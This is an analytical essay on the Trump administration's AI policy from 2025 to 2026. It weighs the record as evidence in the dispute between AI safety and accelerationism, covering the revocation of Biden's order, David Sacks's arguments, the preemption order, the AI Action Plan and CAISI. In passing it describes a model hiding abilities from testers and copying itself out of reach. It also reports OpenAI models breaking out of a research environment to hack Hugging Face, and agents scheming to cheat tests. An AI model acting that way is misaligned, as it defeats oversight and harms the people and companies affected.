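# The Trump administration's AI policy as evidence in the dispute between AI safety and accelerationism

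## What was revoked in January 2025, and what a policy can prove

Federal policy on artificial intelligence in the United States has come mainly from executive orders, which are written instructions from a president to federal agencies. A president can issue one, or revoke a predecessor's, without a vote of Congress. Joe Biden signed a long order on AI in October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. His administration later published an AI Action Plan, renamed the AI Safety Institute and, in 2026, intervened in the release of particular models. This record is now cited by two camps that disagree about how dangerous AI is, as proof of which side has won in Washington.

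As a political side, AI safety includes people who think frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) could do harm on a very large scale, and that this frontier risk is serious enough to justify testing, binding rules or a slower pace. They disagree a good deal about which of these measures are needed. Some would be content if companies tested their models before release and told the government the results, while others want development to stop for a while. They all argue that checking has to come first because some harms cannot be undone, and that a company racing its competitors has little reason to check for long.

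Accelerationists want AI to advance as fast as possible and regard regulation or delay as the greater danger. They argue that delay also does harm, for example when patients wait longer for a drug or a country loses its technical lead to China. They also suspect that early rules mostly protect the large companies that can afford to comply. An accelerationist can accept that criminals will misuse AI and still doubt that a federal reporting scheme would stop them.

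Frontier risk covers two different dangers. Misuse risk is the danger that people use a model to do serious harm, as when someone with no laboratory training gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen. Loss of control is the danger that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend and that nobody can correct or stop it. For example, a model might hide its abilities from its testers and later copy itself onto computers outside its developer's reach. A government can take misuse very seriously, because it resembles familiar problems of weapons and espionage, while giving no thought to loss of control.

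### What Biden's order required

Both dangers appear in Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and the Federal Register printed as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order applies its strictest provisions to "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. It gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automating powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control or oversight through deception, which is loss of control.

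Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company developing such a model or intending to. Companies had to describe their training plans, the security around that training, and who held the model's weights. Weights are the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, so anyone who steals them has the model. Companies also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make the system misbehave. Until the government wrote guidance on such tests, the reports had to include whatever a company had found about biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and the model's ability to replicate itself.

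The reporting duty applied, until Commerce set other conditions, to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations, or more than 10²³ if it learned mainly from biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report, with the threshold set at a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster at that threshold, running at full capacity, would need about eleven and a half days to perform 10²⁶ operations. Biden relied for legal authority on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. In a separate provision, he used emergency economic powers to direct Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

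Section 4.2 required companies to share their test results, but it did not require them to pass the tests or get permission before releasing a model.

Most of the order's stated principles had little to do with pathogens or runaway systems. Biden committed agencies to fighting discrimination by AI in hiring, housing and health care, to giving workers and unions a say in how employers use it, and to protecting consumers and privacy. He also set out to manage the government's own use of AI, and the White House budget office later issued two memoranda on this. These commitments were a major reason Republicans disliked the order.

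### How much protection the revocation removed

Commerce used the reporting power once. On 26 January 2024, its Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The bureau described the survey in the Federal Register (2024) that September, when it proposed a permanent rule. Under the proposal, companies would notify the bureau every quarter of any training run above 10²⁶ operations, past or planned for the next six months, and answer follow-up questions within 30 days. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that the paperwork would take a total of 5,000 hours a year. It also said the computing threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use" at the time.

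The rule never became final. The Biden administration left office without publishing a final version, according to *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next*, an explainer from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours safeguards. The proposal would have added section 702.7 to the federal regulations, but in July 2026 Part 702 still ended at section 702.6 in eCFR's *Title 15*, the government's continuously updated edition of them. Commerce proposed a companion rule on foreign cloud customers in January 2024, and that had not become final when Biden left either.

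Press accounts from the week of the revocation make the loss sound larger. Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) reported an immediate halt to key safety and transparency requirements. *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, likewise listed the sharing of test results among the things that stopped on 20 January. Americans for Responsible Innovation judged the immediate impact "limited". These accounts are compatible, because Trump ended a standing instruction under which Commerce had collected information once and was preparing to collect it quarterly. There was no regulation to repeal, and he could not repeal the statute. The Bureau of Industry and Security still cites section 705 of the Defense Production Act as its authority for compulsory industry surveys, so Trump or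 any successor could order the AI survey again without asking Congress.

The revocation in January 2025 mainly removed protections that had not yet taken effect. The loss still matters, because the bureau expected the number of reporting companies to grow as the technology advanced. A scheme that covered almost no companies in 2024 would have covered more of the frontier each year. But the Biden administration had not finished building its system of federal oversight, so the revocation did not dismantle a working one.

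### Two orders, three days apart

Trump revoked Biden's AI order through Executive Order 14148, which he signed on 20 January 2025 and the White House published as *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Many accounts wrongly attribute the revocation to a different order. Executive Order 14148 revokes 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda in one list, lettered from (a) to (zzz). The AI order is item (ggg), the fifty-ninth, between an order on COVID-19 vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. In the opening statement of purpose, Trump objects to diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism". The text mentions artificial intelligence only in item (ggg), as part of the revoked order's title.

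Executive Order 14179 followed on 23 January. The confusion began the same day, when a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), listed the revocation of Biden's order among the new order's effects. In a letter of 17 March 2025 to the Speaker of the House, Trump correctly reported that 14148 had revoked 14110. The notes to the US Code, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Definitions*, also attribute the revocation to 14148.

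*Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Federal Register's text of Executive Order 14179, is barely more than a page long and is worth reading in order.

- Section 1, on purpose, credits free markets and research institutions for American leadership and calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". It also contains the phrase "revokes certain existing AI policies", though no later clause revokes anything, and this probably helped the error along.
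- Section 2 is a single sentence of policy. The United States is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and the sentence names human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security as the ends.
- Section 3 defines AI by pointing to the same statute that Biden's order used.
- Section 4 gives the president's advisers on science, on AI and cryptocurrency, and on national security 180 days to submit an action plan. That period ran out on 22 July 2025, and the White House published the AI Action Plan the next day.
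- Section 5 tells the same three officials to review everything agencies had done under the order "revoked" three days before. Agencies must suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicts with the policy in section 2, or propose to, and must grant exemptions where they cannot finish at once. The budget office gets 60 days to rewrite its two memoranda on federal AI use.
- Section 6 is standard legal wording.

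Trump's order does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "catastrophic", and "safe" appears only once, in the title of Biden's order. Trump's order neither protects programmes that test models for help with biological weapons nor singles them out for removal. But the review in section 5 required officials to judge each inherited programme against a policy that includes national security, so a sufficiently hawkish reviewer could keep such a programme.

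### What the revocation is evidence of

A fact favours one reading of a government over another only if the fact is likelier on the first reading than on its rival. Bayes' rule puts this exactly. For two readings A and B and an observed fact E,

$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)}$$

Only the last ratio changes the odds between the two readings. However dramatic E was, if it was about equally likely under both readings, the ratio is close to 1 and we have learned almost nothing from E about which is right.

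The revocation is a good example because many different motives would have produced it. The Republican Party (2024) promised the repeal in its platform, saying that the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. Trump had already pledged it at a rally in Iowa in December 2023, where, The Washington Times (2024) reported, he also promised to ban the use of AI to censor Americans' speech. Adam Thierer, a technology analyst, objected to the procedure. The R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters* reprints his remarks to a newspaper that the White House should not make AI law "by executive decree". Some Republicans in Congress thought the Defense Production Act was the wrong law to use. Rebecca Grant of the Lexington Institute saw the point as rivalry with China, as the title of her article, *Trump Cleans Up AI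 Policy to Beat China*, shows.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a president who dismissed frontier risk would have had a 95% chance of revoking the order, and one who hated only its civil rights provisions would have had a 90% chance. Someone who considered the two explanations equally likely before the revocation would afterward favor the first by about 51% to 49%.

The revocation is evidence against the view that frontier risk was a top priority for the new administration. A president who gave it that priority could have thrown out the provisions on labour and civil rights and reissued section 4.2 in the same week, but Trump's order of 23 January contains nothing like section 4.2. This evidence is moderate at best, since new presidents spend their first week working through campaign promises, and it applies only to January 2025. In June 2026 Trump signed another AI order, 14409, and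 the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds some of the new order's tasks similar to those in the order he had revoked.

The list of 78 leaves out Biden's separate order on AI data centres and energy, signed on 14 January 2025, and this omission may be more informative than item (ggg). Kevin Frazier (2025), in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, suggested that Trump might have kept the order because he wanted the industry to grow. The dates support this, because the list includes orders signed as late as 16 January, so Trump's staff had not simply run out of time. Keeping the order also fits a preference for building better than it fits plain hostility to Biden's work. Trump replaced it only in July 2025, with an order to speed up permits for data centres.

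### Four kinds of evidence

The rest of the record contains four kinds of evidence: stated aims, legal powers, staff and money, and conduct when a dangerous model appears. They deserve different weight, mostly because some require much more from a government than others.

Officials write stated aims for voters, companies and foreign governments, often all at once, and an aim such as dominance or safety commits them to little. Stated aims matter more when officials have to apply them. The policy sentence in Executive Order 14179, for example, set the standard for reviewing what agencies had done under Biden's revoked AI order.

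Legal powers need careful interpretation as evidence of a president's policy, because statutes outlast administrations. Commerce's power to compel answers under a 1950 law is no evidence of what Trump wants. It would be informative if he created a new power, used an old one on an AI company or gave one up. Staffing and funding are more reliable evidence, since an institute without engineers cannot test a model, whatever its charter promises. But Congress sets the budgets, so the president is only partly responsible for them.

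AI policy demands the most sacrifice when a government faces a dangerous model. If the government holds back the release, an American company loses revenue and, by the administration's own account of the race, the country loses some of its lead. A government that does so anyway has shown that something mattered more to it than speed. That may not have been safety, because officials might want early access for the intelligence agencies or have a quarrel with the company.

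All four are evidence about what the government wants and whose advice it takes. By the same rule of evidence, the revocation tells us almost nothing about whether frontier risk is real. Trump promised the repeal in December 2023, and his party adopted the promise in July 2024. He would have kept it whether or not the models of 2025 could help anyone build a weapon, so the likelihood ratio for that question is almost exactly 1. Accelerationists who treat the repeal as a refutation of AI safety are therefore mistaking the result of an election for evidence about AI systems. Safety advocates would make the same mistake if they treated a later federal intervention as vindication merely because it happened. An intervention would be evidence about the danger only to the extent that officials were responding to something they had learned about the model, such as an unpublished test result.

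## The case that accelerationism won federal policy

Some accelerationists welcome Trump's AI policy and some safety advocates are alarmed by it, but they describe it the same way. They say the administration worries about China and regulation, and treats talk of catastrophe as a distraction from both. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) traces the policy to David Sacks, a technology investor and podcast host who was Trump's AI adviser during the administration's first year. The evidence for their account is what senior officials said from February 2025 onwards, Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, and his reaction in September 2026 when the heads of the leading AI companies asked to slow down.

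### Vance in Paris, Kratsios at the United Nations

Vice-President JD Vance set out the policy at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, three weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order. Britain had hosted the first summit in that series in 2023 and named it the AI Safety Summit. Vance told the delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than safety, and that the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He argued that when a large incumbent asks for safety rules, a government should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. The United States declined to sign the summit's declaration, as did Britain.

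Parts of the speech fit the accelerationist account less well. Vance promised to stop authoritarian governments from stealing American AI and using it for military purposes, and he said he was not dismissing all concerns about safety. That May, Ross Douthat of The New York Times asked him in an interview whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance replied that he did not know, because China might not pause as well. His answer suggests that he did not think the danger was imaginary.

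On 24 September 2025, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. On 14 January 2026, he testified before a House science subcommittee about the AI Action Plan and argued for one national standard in place of differing state laws. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that February, he again rejected global governance of AI and welcomed the fact that the summit's name no longer included "safety".

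Kratsios's speeches are weak evidence of how the administration views frontier risk. American administrations that guard national sovereignty have rejected the authority of international criminal courts and seabed regulators, but this doesn't imply that they doubted war crimes occur. A president who took loss of control of AI very seriously might still refuse to let a UN body manage it. Vance's speech is somewhat stronger evidence because he compared safety with opportunity and said that opportunity deserved attention.

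### Sacks's argument

Sacks was the White House "AI and crypto czar", an informal title for a part-time special adviser, when he made his best-known attacks on AI safety. On 9 August 2025 he wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". He meant forecasts of a rapid take-off, in which the leading model improves itself, leaves its rivals behind and soon becomes a superintelligence. Sacks pointed out that the leading models performed similarly and that several companies were competing hard. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, calls his view "goldilocks", because it holds that AI will improve gradually and neither destroy humanity nor replace most workers.

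This is an empirical argument, and it could have turned out right. If capability grows slowly and many companies have it, then no single system can overpower the rest, and people can correct mistakes as they appear. But the argument depended on a trend continuing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, took the opposite view in an essay that October, writing that developers were growing powerful systems they did not fully understand. Albergotti explains the underlying worry, which is that such systems might eventually learn to improve themselves. By September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was citing AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI as a reason to slow down. Sacks has not relied much on the 2025 forecast in his later statements.

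On 14 October 2025, Sacks wrote in a post that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (reported the same day in Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that an industry, or one firm in it, bends regulation to its own advantage. Sacks's theory was that Anthropic frightens governments into writing rules that only it and a few others can afford to follow. He also held Anthropic "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

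According to Gizmodo, Clark replied that working with start-ups had changed the company's views on regulation and on the importance of a federal standard. Albergotti, who had listened to corporate spin for years, thought that Clark and Amodei meant what they said. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) describes an August 2026 exchange in which Amodei answered at length. He said that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies down and favour smaller ones, and pointed to exemptions for firms below a certain revenue or training budget. Those exemptions weaken the charge with respect to start-ups, but they don't help a rival that wants to reach the frontier, which was probably Sacks's better point. Either way, a person's motive for giving a warning doesn't affect whether the warning is correct.

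People have questioned Sacks's motives too. The New York Times reported on 30 November 2025 that he held 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI, and that he stood to gain from policies he was helping to write. White House lawyers had given him two ethics waivers. Sacks denied any conflict and said he had sold or was selling most of the relevant assets. If the allegation is fair, his words are weaker evidence of what he believes about AI, but no weaker as evidence of whose advice Trump takes.

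### The adviser after he left

Sacks stepped down as czar in March 2026 and now co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which advises the president but cannot make rules. His statements since then are therefore not government policy.

Sacks's departure only slightly weakens the accelerationist reading, though. Basu describes him as a powerful outside adviser with direct access to Trump. David Friedberg, another host of Sacks's podcast, *All-In*, sits on the same council, along with the investor Marc Andreessen and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. A third host, Chamath Palihapitiya, was among those being discussed that September as a possible new czar. Sacks has also endorsed a midterm campaign operation of more than $100 million against candidates who favour tougher regulation. The White House spokesman Kush Desai responded that Trump listens to a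 variety of experts and that his open line to technology leaders has widened America's lead.

In August 2026 Sacks attacked the idea of a federal regulator as "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue driving licences and are known for their queues. He argued that models would wait a long time for testing and approval, and that China would not impose the same delay on itself. He added that Amodei thought frontier AI too powerful to distribute, while he and his allies thought it "too powerful to centralize". Sacks was conceding that the technology is dangerous in some hands, and he feared that a government and one or two companies would decide who may use it.

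Kahn, who edits Fortune's AI coverage, was unpersuaded. He noted that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content, and that America won the Cold War while regulating nuclear material fairly strictly. These are fair replies to the claim that any regulation loses the race, but neither shows how much harm waiting for approval would do. A three-month delay matters more in AI, where leading models go out of date within a year, than in reactor construction.

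Sacks set out the rest of his position over the weekend of 12 and 13 September, after Amodei had called for a slower pace. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the companies the easiest way to prevent superintelligence was to agree among themselves not to build it. He wrote that they should go ahead and slow down if they wished, but should stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also told them to "stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability", a line that *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) highlights too.

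Under product liability, a person whom a defective product injures can sue the maker for damages. The threat of paying encourages care, but only up to what the maker can pay. If an accident would do harm H with probability p, and the company is worth W, then

$$\text{expected liability} = p \times \min(H, W)$$

while the expected cost to everybody is p × H. For any harm smaller than the company's worth the two are equal, and the company has good reason to be careful. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. Amodei's essay warned that a swarm of AI agents might soon do damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars or more, and damages could in principle cover much of that range. A disaster costing $10 trillion would leave a company of that size facing less than a tenth of the bill, and after human extinction there would be nobody to sue.

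Sacks's remedy therefore makes little sense unless one expects AI accidents to be about as large as familiar ones and gives little weight to the possibility of much larger ones. The remedy is better evidence of his view of frontier risk than his use of the word "doomer".

Relying on liability also leaves a practical gap. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, agrees that companies should pay for the damage they cause, but says this is no argument against regulating them. He cites the investor Mark Cuban's reply to Sacks, which pointed out that somebody would still have to pass new laws for AI or work out how existing ones apply. The European Union has done some of this work. Constantin reports that it treats standalone software as a product under strict liability from 9 December 2026. American courts have not settled the question.

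Companies are also less free to slow down than Sacks suggested. Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California. They claimed that the companies had broken antitrust law by agreeing to coordinate a slowdown, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). No court had ruled on the claim, and the suit may be weak. But a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, and coordinating with them risks litigation, which is why Amodei had asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The administration dismissed the companies' wider request for an antitrust exemption as "moat-digging", as reported in Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that the work could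 begin without an exemption.

### An order against state AI laws

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on 11 December 2025. It declares a policy of American AI dominance through a "minimally burdensome" national framework and is aimed at the states. Under the Constitution, a valid federal law preempts, or overrides, a conflicting state law. But an executive order is not a statute, so Trump could not void a state law by signing one and relied instead on the powers he already had.

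Trump gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to sue states over AI laws that conflict with the policy, for example on the ground that they interfere with interstate commerce. He gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to publish a list of state AI laws that officials consider onerous. States with laws on the list may lose part of their money from a federal broadband programme of about $42 billion, and other agencies must consider attaching similar conditions to their grants. Trump also directed the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal law on deception overrides state rules that make models alter truthful answers, and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard. He told Sacks and Kratsios to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt state AI laws by statute.

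The order deserves more weight than any of the speeches because it assigned lawyers, deadlines and money to the aim. Trump also signed it despite political opposition that would have deterred a president who cared only mildly about removing AI rules. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and an attempt to attach one to the annual defence bill had failed just before Trump signed the order. Some Republican governors, including Ron DeSantis of Florida, objected to federal interference.

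The administration's view of frontier risk is harder to infer from the order. The only state law that Trump criticises by name is Colorado's, which deals with discrimination by algorithms. That criticism fits a dispute over civil rights at least as well as it fits indifference to catastrophe, and it continues the campaign against "ideological bias" in Executive Order 14179. A draft that leaked in November 2025 went further. Its drafters attacked California's law on frontier AI, which makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, as the product of speculation about catastrophic risk. They also blamed such laws on a fear-based strategy of regulatory capture, nearly repeating what Sacks had said the month before. The signed version omits both passages. So someone near the top of the administration held the view that accelerationists attribute to all of it, but a colleague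 thought it unwise to publish.

The exemptions support the accelerationist reading because they show which dangers Trump's staff chose to let the states keep regulating. Trump said the bill that Sacks and Kratsios were to draft must not preempt state laws on child safety, most data-centre infrastructure or the states' own use of AI. The list does not include laws on catastrophic risk, although a closing phrase allows further topics.

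Preemption can be compatible with safety. Clark favours a federal standard, and many safety advocates would accept one set of strict national rules in place of fifty sets of state rules. The problem is removing state rules before there is anything to replace them. In August 2026, Kahn could still repeat the computer scientist Stuart Russell's quip that a San Francisco sandwich shop has to obey more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic, though Kahn added that this was now truer of federal law than of California's. In September 2026, the sponsors of the three strongest state laws on frontier AI published a joint warning in defence of those laws, which were of the kind Trump had left unprotected. New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) cites recent cases of AI agents scheming to cheat on tests and hacking real companies.

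### The "hoax" posts and what came after

The events behind Trump's most quoted statements on AI began in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the government to help build the means to slow AI development if necessary, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. In early September Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction in the not too distant future.

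Amodei published his essay on Saturday 12 September. He wrote that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like the one in July "could be capable of taking over the entire internet". Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the same day that they agreed.

Trump's first response was fairly mild. CNA's *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026) reports that on the Sunday he said "very negative forces" were exaggerating the dangers. He left open the possibility of some rules and limits, according to the Greek broadcaster Skai.gr's *Τραμπ για κινδύνους τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026), though he did not support a slowdown.

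Trump changed his tone on Monday 14 September. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) quotes a series of social media posts in which he said that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was a hoax. He wrote that only China was happy about the conspiracy against AI and data centres, and that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". That afternoon he phoned Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at the *All-In* summit, and told the audience over the speaker that "the robots will not be taking over". Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, notes that Trump was adding his own grievances to a story his Silicon Valley allies already told. Sacks had been attributing the alarm to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex".

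No federal official had dismissed loss of control so flatly, and Trump probably would not have chosen those words if he privately feared it. But in the same posts he boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. The New Daily's *Trump* (2026) quotes him claiming "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". He denied that machines would take over, but insisted that the companies building them might misbehave and that he could restrain them. Accelerationists who want the government to leave AI companies alone should find that boast uncomfortable.

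The posts were also a poor guide to what Trump would say next. On 19 September he announced an "AI Force" and ruled out a slowdown, according to CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"* (2026). Two days later he mocked the doom warnings again, as Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) reports. On 29 September he signed a voluntary accord with AI companies that includes internal and external reviews of the technology, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

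Trump had softened further by November. On November 20, the day after he met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, he said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) quotes his remark that superintelligence "may be too super". The short Chinese record of the meeting adds little detail, so the guardrails may amount to nothing. Still, officials had for two years cited China as the reason America could not restrain itself, and the president was now proposing restraint together with China. He did not accept a slower pace of development in any of these statements, and that consistent refusal is better evidence of his policy than the word "hoax".

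### Opposing regulation and denying danger

Sacks does not quite fit the assumption, on which much of the accelerationist case rests, that people who fight AI regulation must think AI is safe. *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that he told Bloomberg on 14 September that ensuring the safety of its products was a company's basic duty, and that the companies seemed to be bargaining over it. He also said that the United States should set some standards for transparency and auditing, provided the auditors were truly independent. Californian lawmakers had asked for something fairly similar. Yet he also said of the public's fear, "I think this is becoming a panic," in an interview reported in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026).

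This objection seriously weakens the claim that the administration considers all frontier risk fictional. It weakens the claim that accelerationists set the policy much less, because accelerationists can believe that AI poses risks, and Sacks is still an accelerationist despite the audits.

Reports of division inside the White House are harder to reconcile with the claim that accelerationism won. Basu writes that Anthropic's unusually capable Mythos model rattled officials in May 2026 so much that they considered government oversight of frontier models before release, and planned a 90-day review. Sacks and industry leaders told Trump that three months was an eternity in frontier AI and that China would use the time, and Trump weakened the plan. The episode confirms that Sacks still had influence two months after leaving his post. But other officials had taken the opposite side over Mythos,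 and Trump gave them part of what they wanted by keeping a shorter review, so the accelerationists did not win outright.

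## The case that work on frontier risk continued as national security

In May 2026, officials could consider reviewing frontier models partly because the Commerce Department still employed people who knew how to test them. The Biden administration had set up the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) to do that testing. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 but kept it open. Seven weeks later, the White House gave it more work in the AI Action Plan.

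This history supports a second reading of the record, in which the administration dropped the word "safety" and the work on discrimination and misinformation that Republicans associated with it. On this reading, the administration kept much of the technical work because defence officials also want to know what a model can do.

### What the Action Plan recommends

The plan's three pillars are accelerating innovation, building infrastructure, and leading in diplomacy and security. The White House's official outline, *America's AI Action Plan*, divides the pillars into thirty headings. The full text, copied in the AGORA policy database as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), lists more than 90 recommended actions under those headings. Sacks was one of the three advisers Trump had told to write the plan, so he shares responsibility for its passages on weapons and on controlling AI.

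Five of the headings deal with frontier risk or with research that bears on it. They contain 18 of the actions, about a sixth of the total. The main ones are these:

| Heading | Recommended action | Lead agency | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and control | A research programme on understanding and controlling AI systems | DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation | "launch" |
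| Evaluations | Guidelines for agencies that test AI systems themselves | NIST, including CAISI | "publish" |
| Evaluations | Meetings at least twice a year on how to build tests | CAISI | "convene" |
| National security risks in frontier models | Tests of frontier systems for dangerous abilities | CAISI | "evaluate", in partnership with developers |
| National security risks in frontier models | Tests of adversaries' AI for backdoors and other weaknesses | CAISI | "evaluate and assess" |
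| Biosecurity | Use of DNA suppliers that screen orders and customers | None named | "require" |
| Biosecurity | Data sharing among suppliers to spot malicious customers | White House science office | "convene" |
| Incident response | Standards and equipment for teams that respond to AI failures | NIST, including CAISI | "partner" |
| Incident response | Changes to the federal cybersecurity playbooks | None named | "modify" |

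The White House listed all of these as "Recommended Policy Actions", so even the word "require" binds nobody until an agency writes a rule or changes the terms of a grant. The biosecurity item would then bind laboratories that take federal research money, and the plan calls for enforcement instead of voluntary attestation. The new playbooks would require federal security officers to consult CAISI and others. Nothing under the five headings would require an AI company to do anything. The plan comes closest to setting a condition on frontier developers in its procurement advice, which is that the government should buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias".

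In the passage on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, the White House says that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". Among safety researchers, "control" means keeping a model from doing harm even if it is trying to. The White House justifies the research by saying that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence, where lives are at stake. Someone who feared loss of control would fund much the same research for a different reason, so this item is good evidence that officials wanted the work to continue but doesn't reveal much about what they feared.

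The plan is more direct about misuse. It warns that the most powerful systems may soon pose new risks of cyberattack and of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It also gives a reason to test American models in particular: the United States leads, so the dangers in its models preview what foreign adversaries will have later. This argument makes testing part of the race with China, which probably helped keep testing in a document called "Winning the Race".

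Most of the plan aims to speed up AI development. It directs the White House budget office to find and repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI, and to steer discretionary AI money away from states whose laws might make that money less effective. It also tells officials to review the Federal Trade Commission's Biden-era investigations for theories of liability that burden innovation. The plan promises a supportive environment for open-weight models, which anyone can download, and lets developers decide whether to release their models openly. That decision matters for frontier risk because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

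The plan also calls for NIST to revise its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, by removing references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. None of these is a frontier risk. Trump's staff would probably have listed concern about AI-assisted weapons for removal too if they had regarded it as part of the same ideology.

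Specialists who worry about frontier risk liked much of the AI Action Plan. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (2025), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, listed the national security tests first and the research on interpretability and control second. He added that the plan's value would depend on what agencies did with it. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, annotated the plan in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025). Caleb Withers wrote that it had been unclear whether CAISI would survive under Trump, and hoped its central role would now help it attract talent. His colleague Morgan Peirce called the incident-response items "welcome but insufficient" because they relied on sharing information when government and industry needed to plan and rehearse together. Another colleague, Janet Egan, thought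 that protecting model weights from theft might eventually require mandatory rules.

Bullock and the CNAS researchers disagreed about how the plan would affect state AI laws. Bullock thought it wisely rejected the sweeping moratorium that the Senate had voted down, and he found no large stream of federal AI money to withhold from states anyway. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS suspected that the administration was seeking a similar effect through funding, and that the deterrent would depend on how broadly it interpreted "AI-related". Chilukuri was closer to the truth, since Trump targeted states' broadband money five months later in Executive Order 14365.

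### From AISI to CAISI

AISI never had power over companies. Biden's officials announced it in 2023. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models before release so it could suggest improvements. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a wiki entry, puts AISI's initial budget at $10 million. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left in February 2025. AISI's last draft guidelines under Biden covered biological weapons and other threats to national security, as well as more common harms such as child sexual abuse material, according to TechYes' *Trump ai safety institute name mission change*.

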